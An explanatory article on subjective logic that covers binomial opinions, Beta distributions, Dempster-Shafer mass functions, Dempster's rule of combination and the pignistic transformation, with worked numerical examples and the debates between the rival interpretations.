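# Subjective logic: binomial opinions, Beta distributions and Dempster-Shafer theory

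## Why one probability may not seem enough

Subjective logic is a calculus for reasoning with uncertain probabilities. The computer scientist Audun Jøsang introduced it in 1997, while looking for a way to represent trust in security systems. It assigns a proposition an opinion instead of the single number used in ordinary probability theory. An opinion consists of a belief, a disbelief, an amount of uncertainty and a starting probability. Mathematically, it can be read either as a statement in Dempster-Shafer theory, a theory of evidence that lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted, or as a probability distribution over an unknown probability.

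Suppose a coin may be bent. Ada tosses it 1,000 times, sees 500 heads, and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 1/2. Ben has never tossed it and has no reason to favour either side, so he also says 1/2. Their answers don't show that Ada knows far more about the coin than Ben does. If they then see ten heads in a row, Ada should barely change her probability, but Ben should raise his a lot.

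The worry is much older than subjective logic. Keynes devoted a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) to the "weight of arguments". Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, explains weight as the quantity of relevant evidence in an argument's premises. Ada's 1/2 has more weight than Ben's. Whether this difference calls for a second number, and of what kind, depends on how one interprets the probability itself.

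### Credence, prior and Bayes' rule

Philosophers call a person's degree of belief in a possibility her credence. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms for credences. Under probabilism, a person's credences in a set of rival possibilities that cover every case must be non-negative and sum to 1. Conditionalization governs change: on learning some evidence e, she should move her credence in a hypothesis h to the value that her old credences gave to h on the supposition of e. Bayes' rule supplies that value:

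P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the prior, the credence in h before the evidence. P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if h is true, and P(e) is its probability averaged over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. The result, P(h | e), is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

A coin is either fair or weighted to land heads nine times in ten, and each possibility has a prior probability of 1/2. The probability that the coin is weighted and lands heads is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the probability that it is fair and lands heads is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After one head, the posterior probability that the coin is weighted is therefore 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. A second head raises it to about 0.76.

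In this example, the credence that the next toss will land heads is an average over credences about whether the coin is fair or weighted. Before any toss, it was 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9, though no one thought the coin's own tendency to land heads was 0.7. People with quite different beliefs about the coin can arrive at the same average, as Ada and Ben have.

### Chance in the world and lack of knowledge

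Writers on risk and statistics separate aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a person's lack of knowledge. Nearly all of Ada's uncertainty about the next toss is aleatory, because she knows how the coin behaves and more tosses would not help her predict the next one. Ben faces the same chance but also does not know how the coin behaves. More tosses would reduce his epistemic uncertainty but not his aleatory uncertainty.

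Jøsang's (2016) conference tutorial, *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, gives a sharper contrast between two probabilities of 1/2. He counts the probability that a tossed coin lands heads as confident. Someone might also put the probability that Oswald killed Kennedy at 1/2, but without confidence. Nobody can rerun the assassination, so there are no observed frequencies to go on.

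He uses the two adjectives a little differently from most writers. In the tutorial they mark two kinds of probability, one based on observed frequencies and the other on an understanding of the situation. A person may hold either kind with or without confidence. Someone who understands how ordinary coins work can therefore give a probability of 1/2 quite confidently without tossing the coin. Ben has less reason for confidence only because his coin may be bent. So the evidence behind a probability need not consist of trials, although trials are by far the easiest kind to count.

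*Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016), the textbook on the subject, raises a practical objection. An analyst has to enter probabilities into a calculation but has no evidence for one of them. She would like to enter "I don't know", but the formalism doesn't allow it. Jøsang argues that she shouldn't enter 0.5 either, because that would mean the proposition and its negation are exactly equally likely, which is informative and "very different from ignorance". An analyst under pressure will enter some figure anyway, and the conclusion will then look as well supported as one based on good data.

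That argument works against a calculation that accepts only single numbers. It is weaker against probability theory as a whole, because statisticians have long had a way to describe Ben's state of mind using probabilities.

### A distribution over the unknown probability

Let p be the coin's own long-run rate of heads. Neither Ada nor Ben knows p, but each can spread credence over its possible values, from 0 to 1. A spread of this kind is a second-order probability, a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. For questions with two answers the usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β, and the density

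f(p) = [Γ(α + β) / (Γ(α) Γ(β))] · p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers, and the fraction in front only makes the area under the curve equal 1. The shape comes from the two powers. A large α piles the curve up towards p = 1 and a large β towards p = 0, while Beta(1, 1) is flat, so that every value of p is equally credible. The mean and variance are

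mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)]

The mean is also the credence in heads on the next toss. The variance measures how widely the credence spreads around the mean. For a fixed mean, the variance shrinks as α + β grows.

The Beta distribution is popular because it is easy to update. If the rate of heads is p and the tosses are independent, a given sequence with r heads and s tails has probability p^r · (1 − p)^s. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by this probability. The exponents add, so the posterior is again a Beta distribution, with parameters α + r and β + s. The update depends only on the counts of heads and tails, so the order of the tosses makes no difference.

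In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), Jøsang considers a process that has given seven positive results and one negative. With a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), these results give Beta(8, 2), whose density at success rate p is 72 · p^7 · (1 − p). The mean is 8/10 = 0.8, the variance is 16/1100, or about 0.0145, and the standard deviation is 0.12. The middle 95 per cent of the distribution runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.97, so the process is very unlikely to fail more often than it succeeds, but its success rate is otherwise quite uncertain. Jøsang mistakenly calls the mean, 0.8, the "most likely value" of the rate. The density peaks at 7/8, the observed frequency. The mean is lower because the flat prior acts like one extra success and one extra failure.

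Ada and Ben now look quite different. If both began with the flat prior, Ben still has Beta(1, 1) and Ada has Beta(501, 501).

| Evidence | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean after ten more successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: no tosses | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.917 |
| 7 successes, 1 failure | Beta(8, 2) | 0.800 | 0.121 | 0.900 |
| Ada: 500 heads, 500 tails | Beta(501, 501) | 0.500 | 0.016 | 0.505 |

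The distributions also show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from ignorance. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss is 0.25 for both Ada and Ben. That variance is the sum of the average of p(1 − p), which comes from chance, and the variance of p, which comes from not knowing the coin. The two parts are about 0.167 and 0.083 for Ben, and 0.24975 and 0.00025 for Ada.

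This reasoning assumes that the rate p stays the same from toss to toss, and it requires a choice of prior. Ben's flat prior is common for a person who knows nothing about p, but he could have chosen another. The prior alone determines his estimate when there is no data, and it has little effect after a thousand tosses.

### The opinion as Jøsang's answer

Jøsang proposes recording the evidence in the statement of belief itself. A binomial opinion about a proposition x is a quadruple (b, d, u, a). Belief b is the share of a person's total belief committed to x, disbelief d is the share committed to not-x, and the uncertainty mass u is the share committed to neither, so b + d + u = 1. The base rate a is the probability the person would give x before any evidence. Seven successes and one failure, with a base rate of one half, give the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5). The projected probability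 P = b + a·u reduces an opinion to a single number by sharing out the uncertainty according to the base rate. Here it is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, the mean of Beta(8, 2). Ben's opinion is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), which is called vacuous because u = 1. Ada's is close to (0.499, 0.499, 0.002, 0.5), which is almost dogmatic, since a dogmatic opinion has u = 0. Both have a projected probability of 1/2, but they differ in u. The shares b, d and u also form a mass function, the basic object of Dempster-Shafer theory.

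A simpler remedy would be to add a third truth value, "undefined", as the logician Stephen Kleene did. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, a draft that preceded the textbook, uses a fair coin to show the problem with this. If "this toss lands heads" is undefined for each toss, Kleene's rules make "every toss lands heads" undefined too, however long the series. Yet that claim is almost certainly false when the series is long enough. The value "undefined" includes no starting probability that could shrink as tosses are added. In an opinion, the base rate supplies that probability.

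Subjective logic deals with incomplete knowledge about sharply defined categories, though readers sometimes mistake it for a kind of fuzzy logic, which deals with vague categories. Someone who knows a man's height to the centimetre may still hesitate to call him tall, and further measurement would not settle the question. Fuzzy logic expresses this hesitation as a precise degree of membership in the class of tall people. In the example from Jøsang's tutorial on subjective logic, an aircraft is exactly one of friendly, enemy or civilian, and the observer does not know which but could find out with more evidence.

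### From a theory of trust to a textbook

According to the preface of his textbook, Jøsang had the idea in 1996, as a Norwegian doctoral student visiting Queensland University of Technology in Australia. He needed a formal representation of trust for his thesis and found no adequate model in the literature. The University of Oslo, where he later became a professor, lists a 1997 paper by him, *Artificial Reasoning with Subjective Logic*, written for a workshop on commonsense reasoning in Perth. A journal received the fuller account, *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, in February 1998 and published it in 2001. It already included the link to Beta distributions, rules for "and", "or" and "not", and two rules for handling other people's testimony.

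The textbook followed in 2016. In it, Jøsang made two decades of notation consistent and corrected some of the operators he had published earlier. Some terms had also changed since the 2001 paper, which uses "relative atomicity" for the base rate and "probability expectation" for the projected probability. By 2016 the calculus had also spread beyond trust. In *Subjective Networks*, Ivanovska, Jøsang and colleagues (2015) set out to extend it to Bayesian networks, which are graphs that represent how variables depend on one another.

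### What is in dispute

Everyone in the argument agrees that Ada and Ben are in different positions, but they disagree about whether describing the difference requires more than ordinary probability. Jøsang presents subjective logic as an extension of probability calculus that can express ignorance in a way single probabilities cannot. A Bayesian can reply that the Beta distribution already contains all the information in the opinion.

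Other critics of the single number give up the single distribution as well. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a short piece published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes an approach in which a person holds a set of probability functions. Ben's set would give widely scattered values for heads, and these values would often get closer together as tosses came in.

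Lance Kaplan of the US Army Research Laboratory, a co-author of *Subjective Networks*, says in the foreword to Jøsang's textbook that he sides with the Bayesians. If a Bayesian model represents its environment accurately, an engineer can simulate that environment many times and check that the method performs as it should. Kaplan knew of no statistical verification of any belief theory, only examples that seemed persuasive. Subjective logic interested him because it ties beliefs to Beta distributions and their counterparts for more than two outcomes, and because its rules approximate full Bayesian reasoning about unknown probabilities with less computation. He wrote in 2016 that much work was still needed to establish when the approximation is good.

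## Mass, belief and plausibility in Dempster-Shafer theory

An opinion can leave part of a person's belief committed to neither x nor not-x. Dempster-Shafer theory extends this idea to questions with any number of answers, where a person can commit part of her belief to a group of answers without dividing it among them. Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, worked out the mathematics in the 1960s for problems in statistical inference. Glenn Shafer, who had attended his course, turned it into a general theory of evidence in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*.

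Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls that he found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies and chances but not for degrees of belief. He decided to "surrender the word probability to the objective concept" and build a separate theory around the word "belief". The nineteenth-century logician William Donkin had described probability as a way of distributing belief among hypotheses. Shafer took this literally but assigned some portions of belief to groups of hypotheses without dividing them among the members. Jeff Barnett, one of several Californian artificial intelligence researchers who had taken up Shafer's book, introduced the name "Dempster-Shafer theory" in 1981.

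### Frames and mass functions

The theory starts with a question and a frame Ω, a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive answers. People build frames from what they know, so a frame can leave out the truth. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, gives the example of risk analysis, where many industrial disasters have come from scenarios that nobody foresaw. A frame can also be too coarse for the evidence. If a clue suggests that a burglary was an inside job, it can affect the result only if the frame distinguishes insiders from outsiders.

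A mass function m gives each subset A of the frame a number between 0 and 1, subject to two conditions:

m(∅) = 0

Σ m(A) = 1, summing over all subsets A of Ω

The mass m(A) is the share of belief that the evidence commits to A as a whole and to nothing more specific. Denœux (2016), in *Representation of evidence*, illustrates this with a murder that has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness reports only that the murderer was a man. The witness is drunk 20 per cent of the time, and a drunk witness's report is worthless. So the report has an 80 per cent chance of meaning that the murderer is Peter or John, and a 20 per cent chance of meaning nothing:

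m({Peter, John}) = 0.8

m({Peter, John, Mary}) = 0.2

The 0.2 doesn't count against the men or in favour of Mary, because the murderer may have been a man even if the witness was drunk. The mass function assigns the 0.8 to the set containing Peter and John, without dividing it between them.

If all the mass is on the whole frame, the mass function is vacuous, meaning the evidence carries no information. If all the mass is on single answers, the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution.

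### Belief and plausibility

Belief in A adds up the mass of every set that lies wholly inside A. Plausibility adds up the mass of every set that has at least one member in common with A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), summing over the non-empty sets B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), summing over the sets B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

The belief Bel(A) measures how far the evidence supports A. The plausibility Pl(A) measures how far the evidence does not count against A, and equals 1 − Bel(not-A). Their values in the murder case are as follows.

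| Proposition | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Peter or John did it | 0.8 | 1 |
| Mary did it | 0 | 0.2 |
| Peter did it | 0 | 1 |
| Peter did not do it | 0 | 1 |

Belief in a proposition and belief in its negation can therefore sum to less than 1. For "Mary did it" and its negation they sum to 0.8, and for "Peter did it" and its negation they sum to 0. The missing belief is the mass of the sets that contain both members consistent with the proposition and members consistent with its negation. For example, the 0.8 assigned to {Peter, John} counts towards neither Peter's guilt nor his innocence. The missing mass is also the width of the belief interval, which runs from Bel(A) to Pl(A). An ordinary probability distribution gives no mass to such sets, so Bel(A) equals Pl(A) and the two beliefs sum to 1.

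The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* uses an example to show how belief functions separate ignorance from known chances. Sophia, who knows hardly anything about wine, is certain that a Schilcher is either red or white but has no evidence for either colour. Her belief is 0 in red, 0 in white and 1 in "red or white". For a coin she knows to be fair, her belief is 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails. Schilcher is in fact a rosé, which Sophia has never heard of, so her frame for the wine omits the correct colour.

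### Combining two bodies of evidence

Suppose exactly one of flu, a cold and an allergy explains a patient's symptoms. A temperature reading points to an infection, so its mass function m₁ assigns 0.6 to {flu, cold} and 0.4 to the whole frame. A skin test points to an allergy, so its mass function m₂ assigns 0.5 to {allergy} and 0.5 to the frame.

Dempster's rule multiplies each mass in m₁ by each mass in m₂ and assigns the product to the intersection of the two sets.

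| | Skin test: {allergy}, 0.5 | Skin test: frame, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature: {flu, cold}, 0.6 | ∅, 0.30 | {flu, cold}, 0.30 |
| Temperature: frame, 0.4 | {allergy}, 0.20 | frame, 0.20 |

The product 0.30 has landed on the empty set, since no illness is both an infection and an allergy in this frame. This is the conflict, κ. The rule discards it and divides the other products by 1 − κ, so that they sum to 1 again:

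κ = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), summing over pairs with B ∩ C = ∅

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = [1 / (1 − κ)] · Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), summing over pairs with B ∩ C = A, for A ≠ ∅

The divisor is 0.7, so the combined masses are 0.429 on {flu, cold}, 0.286 on {allergy} and 0.286 on the frame. The skin test has lowered belief in an infection from 0.6 to 0.429, and the plausibility of an infection is now 0.714. Belief in flu is still 0, since neither test distinguishes flu from a cold.

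Mass functions can be combined in any order, and combining one with a vacuous mass function leaves it unchanged. According to *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018), the vacuous mass function is the only one with this property. The rule is undefined when κ = 1, which means the sources contradict each other completely, and a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh shows that it can give strange results when κ is close to 1.

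This difficulty does not arise when the evidence agrees. If the skin test had also pointed to an infection, with the same mass of 0.5, the uncommitted mass would have been 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and belief in an infection would have risen to 0.8. Bishop George Hooper published this calculation for concurring witnesses in 1699, with reliabilities p₁ and p₂ giving a belief of 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Shafer called −log(1 − p) the weight of evidence, because these weights add when the witnesses agree.

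The multiplication assumes that the sources are independent. If two witnesses repeat the same rumour, the rule counts it twice. Shafer's 1976 book requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence" and a frame detailed enough to show how the evidence interacts. In the burglary, for example, one clue may suggest an insider and another a tall person. If an insider could have reached a high shelf by standing on a stool, the frame has to include that possibility.

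### Conditioning as a special case

Dempster's rule includes ordinary Bayesian conditioning. Let m₁ be a probability distribution P, with all its mass on single answers, and let m₂ give mass 1 to a set B that certainly contains the truth. An answer inside B keeps its mass when the rule intersects it with B, and an answer outside B sends its mass to the empty set. So κ = 1 − P(B), and dividing the surviving masses by P(B) gives

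Bel(A) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B) = P(A | B)

If flu has probability 0.5, a cold 0.3 and an allergy 0.2, ruling out an allergy raises the probability of flu to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and that of a cold to 0.375.

The same step works when m₁ is not a probability distribution. Suppose John has a perfect alibi for the murder. Intersecting each set with {Peter, Mary} turns {Peter, John} into {Peter}, so belief in Peter's guilt rises from 0 to 0.8. The full 0.8 moves to Peter because the mass function had not divided it between him and John. The remaining 0.2 stays uncommitted between Peter and Mary.

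The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld complained that Bayesian theory at least has machinery for deciding whether data are independent, while Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer replied that conditioning also needs an intuitive judgement. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), he illustrates this with the three prisoners puzzle. Art knows that one of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, and he gives each a probability of 1/3. He persuades a guard to name one prisoner who will be released, though the guard may not reveal Art's fate. The guard names Carl. Conditioning on "Carl will be released" raises Art's probability of execution to 1/2, and conditioning on "Bob will be released" would have done the same, so Art seems to have worsened his prospects whichever name the guard gave.

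The mistake is to ignore how the guard chose what to say. If the guard picks between Bob and Carl at random when Art is to be executed, the correct probability of Art's execution remains 1/3. Dempster's rule gives 1/2, as careless conditioning does. Shafer's example rebuts the criticism that only his theory relies on such judgements, but it doesn't provide a general method for making them.

### Bounds on an unknown probability

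The formulas do not specify what a belief of 0.8 measures. Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) starts with a probability distribution over one set and a mapping from each of its members to one or more members of another set. In the murder case, "sober" has probability 0.8 and maps to Peter and John, while "drunk" has probability 0.2 and maps to all three suspects. Because the mapping does not identify a single suspect, it gives each proposition a lower and an upper probability.

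Bel(A) and Pl(A) can naturally be read as bounds on a probability that isn't known exactly. Any way of dividing the 0.8 between Peter and John, and the 0.2 among all three suspects, gives a probability distribution that fits the masses. Bel(A) is the lowest probability that any of these distributions gives to A, and Pl(A) is the highest. Mary's probability of guilt therefore lies between 0 and 0.2.

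This interpretation fits a single mass function well but not Dempster's rule. Under it, the temperature reading means that the probability of an infection is at least 0.6, and the skin test means that the probability of an allergy is at least 0.5. They can't both be true, because the two probabilities would sum to at least 1.1. Someone who took the masses as bounds would have to conclude that at least one of them was wrong. Dempster's rule instead combines them and lowers both.

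Sets of probabilities are also more general than belief functions. Denœux describes a fair coin tossed twice, where the result of the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. Each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads. The lowest possible probability of two heads is 0, and the lowest possible probability of at least one head is 1/2, which occurs when the tosses always match. But every belief function satisfies

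Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A ∩ B)

With these numbers, belief in at least one head would have to be 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1, so no belief function can represent these bounds, even though the situation is ordinary.

Shafer writes in his 1992 response that he chose the name "belief function" to keep people from reading the numbers as bounds on probabilities. The philosopher Peter Williams and others nevertheless read the belief in A as a cautious betting rate, the most a person would pay for a ticket worth 1 if A is true. In his retrospective, Shafer credits Williams and Peter Walley with building a good theory on that idea, but says that "it is a different theory".

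### Messages in random codes

Shafer worked out his own interpretation of the theory after a year at Stanford in 1978–79, where the psychologists Amos Tversky and David Krantz asked him what scale it used to measure evidence. A Bayesian can compare her evidence to a chance device, such as an urn with a known mixture of balls. Shafer proposed comparing it instead to a message whose meaning depends on chance.

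The simplest case is a witness of uncertain reliability. Betty tells Shafer that a tree has fallen on his car, and witnesses like her have proved reliable 90 per cent of the time. Her report gives him a belief of 0.9 that this is true. It gives him a belief of 0, not 0.1, that no tree fell on it, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

For more complicated evidence, Shafer imagined a message sent in a random code. A sender who knows a true statement about the answer encodes it with a code drawn at random from a known list. The receiver knows the chance of each code but not which one was drawn. She decodes the message with every code in turn, and each decoding gives a set of possible answers. The mass of a set is the total chance of the codes that produce it. Belief in A is the total chance of the codes under which the decoded message implies A.

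Dempster's rule makes better sense on this account. Suppose the thermometer works with probability 0.6 and the skin test with probability 0.5, independently, and a faulty instrument's result is meaningless. Then the probability is 0.3 that both work, 0.3 that only the thermometer works, 0.2 that only the skin test works, and 0.2 that neither works. The results contradict each other, so the instruments cannot both be working. Conditioning on the other three cases gives 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, the masses found above. Renormalisation is thus ordinary conditioning, applied to the state of the instruments rather than the patient's illness. It also requires Shafer's assumption that nothing about the choice of messages is systematically misleading.

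*A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) develops a related idea, deriving belief functions from ordinary probabilities when the meaning of the evidence is uncertain. Because this approach tracks the interpretations, it can also combine two pieces of evidence by taking the mass function of their conjunction. Dempster's rule uses only the two mass functions, and every pair of overlapping sets contributes to the result.

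Tversky asked Shafer whether the theory was meant to describe how people reason or to prescribe how they should. Shafer answered that it was meant to do neither. He regarded both his theory and the Bayesian one as ways of assessing evidence that might or might not give persuasive results in a particular problem.

### The probability of a proof

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Pearl (1990) restates Shafer's idea in terms of logic. He treats the evidence as a set of axioms, where it is uncertain which set is the right one. Bel(A) is the total probability of the sets from which A follows. Both A and not-A can have a belief of 0, because a set of axioms may prove neither. Dempster's rule combines each set of axioms from one source with each set from the other, multiplies their probabilities and conditions on the combined axioms being consistent.

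On this reading, belief in A is the probability that the evidence proves A, which may be much lower than the probability that A is true. Sometimes people need the probability of a proof. For example, the manager of a building project may want to know how likely it is that shortages will force her to change the design, not counting changes she might make by choice. Pearl, who raised several objections to the theory, doubted that such cases were common.

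Shafer replied that people turn to belief functions when they cannot construct a convincing probability that A is true. He was also uneasy with the phrase "probability of provability", which suggests an event that recurs with a certain frequency. Witnesses like Betty are reliable nine times in ten, but most of them will be talking about something other than his car, so they won't prove nine times in ten that a tree has fallen on it. The frequency describes their reliability, and only Betty's particular report connects it to the car.

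### From beliefs to bets

A belief interval from 0 to 1 does not tell anyone what odds to accept, and Shafer's book did not deal with decisions. Smets and Kennes (1994), in *The transferable belief model*, proposed keeping the two tasks apart. At what they call the credal level, a person holds her beliefs as a belief function and combines new evidence with it. When she has to act, she converts it into ordinary probabilities at the pignistic level, a name that comes from the Latin word for a stake in a bet. The conversion, called the pignistic transformation, splits the mass of each set equally among its members:

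BetP(ω) = Σ m(A) / |A|, summing over the sets A that contain ω

Here |A| is the number of answers in A. In the medical example, flu gets half of the 0.429 on {flu, cold} and a third of the 0.286 on the frame, for a total of 0.310. Cold gets the same. Allergy gets all of the 0.286 on {allergy} and a third of the 0.286 on the frame, for a total of 0.381. Allergy is now the most probable single answer, although an infection (flu or cold) is still more probable, at 0.619.

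Smets (2005) defended the transformation by appealing to linearity. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two belief functions a person will have. Linearity requires her betting probabilities before the toss to be the average of those she would have after heads and after tails. Smets argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory, which ranks actions by their probability-weighted average value, has to accept linearity. But linearity alone does not require equal shares, since splitting each set's mass in any other fixed proportions would satisfy it too. Deriving equal shares also requires the assumption that all the answers are treated alike.

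That makes the result depend on how finely someone divides the frame. With no evidence, an allergy has a betting probability of 1/3. If a doctor lists two strains of flu separately, it drops to 1/4, though she has learned nothing about allergies. Her belief in an allergy is 0 in both cases. The base rate in an opinion allows unequal shares, so it can keep the starting probability of an allergy at 1/3 however many strains of flu she lists.

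The result can also depend on whether the sources are combined before or after conversion to probabilities. Suppose two independent sources each commit 0.5 to x and leave the rest uncommitted between x and not-x. Smets's scheme combines them first. Dempster's rule gives x a mass of 0.75, and splitting the remaining 0.25 equally gives a betting probability of 0.875. Converting each source first gives two probabilities of 0.75, which the same rule combines into 0.9. A rival conversion, which divides the plausibility of each answer by the sum of the plausibilities of all the single answers, gives 0.8 in either order.

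## Deriving a binomial opinion from a mass function

A mass function can assign belief to many sets of answers, but people often want to know only what it implies about one proposition. Subjective logic therefore reduces the frame to two answers, x and not-x, and expresses the result as a binomial opinion. Three of the opinion's four numbers follow directly from the masses. The fourth, the base rate, was originally calculated by counting answers and was later redefined as a prior probability.

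### Reducing a frame to two answers

Let x be any set of answers other than the empty set and the whole frame. In the medical example, x might be "the patient has an infection", which covers flu and a cold. In 2001, Jøsang sorted the masses according to how their sets relate to x:

b(x) = Σ m(B), summing over the non-empty sets B ⊆ x

d(x) = Σ m(B), summing over the non-empty sets B with B ∩ x = ∅

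u(x) = Σ m(B), summing over the sets B that overlap x but do not lie wholly inside it

Every non-empty set B fits exactly one of these descriptions. If B has no member in common with x, its mass goes to d. If it does have one, then either all its members lie in x and the mass goes to b, or some lie outside and the mass goes to u. The three sums together count each mass once, and the masses sum to 1, so

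b + d + u = 1

The first sum is the formula for Bel(x), so b is the belief in x. The sets that exclude x are the sets inside not-x, so d is the belief in not-x. Since Pl(x) = 1 − Bel(not-x), the plausibility of x is 1 − d, or b + u. The width of the belief interval is therefore u. Shafer called d "doubt", but Jøsang preferred "disbelief" because "doubt" is too weak a word for certainty that x is false.

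Combining the two medical tests with Dempster's rule gave masses of 0.429 on {flu, cold}, 0.286 on {allergy} and 0.286 on the frame. For an infection, these give b = 0.429, d = 0.286 and u = 0.286. For flu, they give b = 0, d = 0.286 and u = 0.714. The uncertainty mass depends on the proposition as well as the evidence, because the 0.429 counts as belief in an infection but as uncertainty about flu.

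### A worked example with four answers

Jøsang's own example has a frame of four answers, x₁ to x₄, and takes x to be the set {x₂, x₃}.

| Set | Mass | Position | Share of the set's answers that lie in x | Mass × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0.10 | outside x | 0 | 0 |
| {x₂} | 0.20 | inside x | 1 | 0.20 |
| {x₃} | 0.20 | inside x | 1 | 0.20 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 0.10 | overlaps x | 1/2 | 0.05 |
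| {x₂, x₃, x₄} | 0.30 | overlaps x | 2/3 | 0.20 |
| whole frame | 0.10 | overlaps x | 1/2 | 0.05 |

The masses on subsets of x sum to b = 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The only mass on a set outside x gives d = 0.10. The masses on sets that overlap both x and its complement sum to u = 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.50.

Jøsang used the pignistic transformation to get a single probability. It splits each set's mass equally among the answers in that set. The last column adds up to this probability, P = 0.70. He called the shares in the fourth column relative atomicities because each is the fraction of a set's smallest parts, or atoms, that belong to x.

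The reduced frame contains only x and not-x, so the individual overlapping sets have disappeared into the 0.50. Splitting that mass equally would give x a probability of 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, which is too low. Jøsang therefore chose the value of a that makes P = b + a·u come out right:

a = (P − b) / u = (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.60

The opinion about x is (0.40, 0.10, 0.50, 0.60).

The value of a here is 0.60, the average of the shares 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, weighted by the masses 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10. Jøsang called it "a constructed value". A simple count would give 0.50, since x contains half of the four answers, and a would have had that value if all the mass had been on the whole frame. So a depends on the evidence. A prior probability can't depend on the evidence in this way, so the a of 2001 differs from the base rate of the later textbook.

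### Kinds of opinion

In his 2013 draft, Jøsang allows binomial opinions both on frames with two answers and on larger frames divided into x and everything else. Only three of an opinion's four numbers can vary freely, because any two of b, d and u determine the third. An opinion can also carry a label for its holder, since two people may hold different opinions about the same proposition.

| Kind of opinion | Condition | Projected probability | Meaning |
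|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | u = 1 | a | total ignorance |
| Uncertain | u > 0 | b + a·u | some belief remains uncommitted |
| Dogmatic | u = 0 | b | an ordinary probability |
| Absolute | b = 1 or d = 1 | 1 or 0 | true or false, as in two-valued logic |

A vacuous opinion is an extreme case of an uncertain one, and an absolute opinion is an extreme case of a dogmatic one. Jøsang chose the word "dogmatic" because he thinks that nobody can be totally certain about anything in the real world, and that someone who can express uncertainty but expresses none is taking an extreme position. He doesn't apply this criticism to people who use ordinary probabilities, because a single number gives them no way to express their uncertainty.

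For frames with more than two answers, a multinomial opinion assigns belief mass to single answers, and a hyper opinion can also assign it to groups of answers. Each has one uncertainty mass for the whole frame and a base rate for every answer. On a frame with two answers, both are the same as a binomial opinion.

### The opinion triangle

Jøsang draws an opinion as a point in an equilateral triangle. The bottom right corner represents total belief, the bottom left total disbelief and the top total uncertainty. Each of b, d and u is the point's distance from the side opposite the corresponding corner, as a fraction of the triangle's height. Dogmatic opinions, which have u = 0, lie on the base, which also serves as a probability scale from 0 on the left to 1 on the right.

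The base rate is a point on this scale, and a line called the director joins it to the top corner. The projector, a line parallel to the director, runs from the opinion down to the base and ends at the projected probability P.

A little geometry explains why this works. The top corner lies above the middle of the base, so an opinion lies above the point b + u/2. Over the full height of the triangle, the director shifts sideways by a − 1/2. The opinion is only u of the way up, so its projector shifts by u·(a − 1/2) and lands at

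b + u/2 + u·(a − 1/2) = b + a·u

The opinion (0.40, 0.10, 0.50, 0.60) lies halfway up the triangle, directly above 0.65 on the base. The director moves 0.10 to the right over the full height of the triangle, so the projector, which starts at half that height, moves 0.05 and meets the base at 0.70. For a vacuous opinion, the projector coincides with the director and meets the base at the base rate.

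Every opinion on the same projector has the same projected probability. With a base rate of 0.60, for example, the masses (0.70, 0.30, 0) and (0.25, 0, 0.75) also give 0.70. This isn't obvious from b, d and u, so Jøsang (2007), in *Probabilistic Logic under Uncertainty*, offered an alternative notation, (P, u, a), which shows the probability directly. The masses can be recovered from it as b = P − a·u and d = 1 − P − u·(1 − a).

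### A belief interval in other words

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues argued in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* (2014) that b, d and u merely restate a belief interval. For example, if the interval for x runs from 0.40 to 0.90, then b = 0.40, d = 0.10 and u = 0.50. Dezert and colleagues also saw no need to start from a larger frame, since experts usually find it easier to judge x and not-x directly than to distribute masses over many sets.

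Jøsang had already acknowledged in 2001 that the three numbers represent "nothing more than the traditional (Belief, Plausibility) pair". He kept all three because they shorten the formulas for operations on opinions. The redundancy is harmless as long as nobody treats the triple as a new theory of uncertainty.

Dezert and colleagues extended the complaint to *a*. The 2001 method computes *P* from the original masses and then solves for *a*. Given *b*, *d* and *u*, knowing *a* is equivalent to knowing *P*, so they suggested stating *P* alongside the interval. The objection is fair when *a* is constructed this way.

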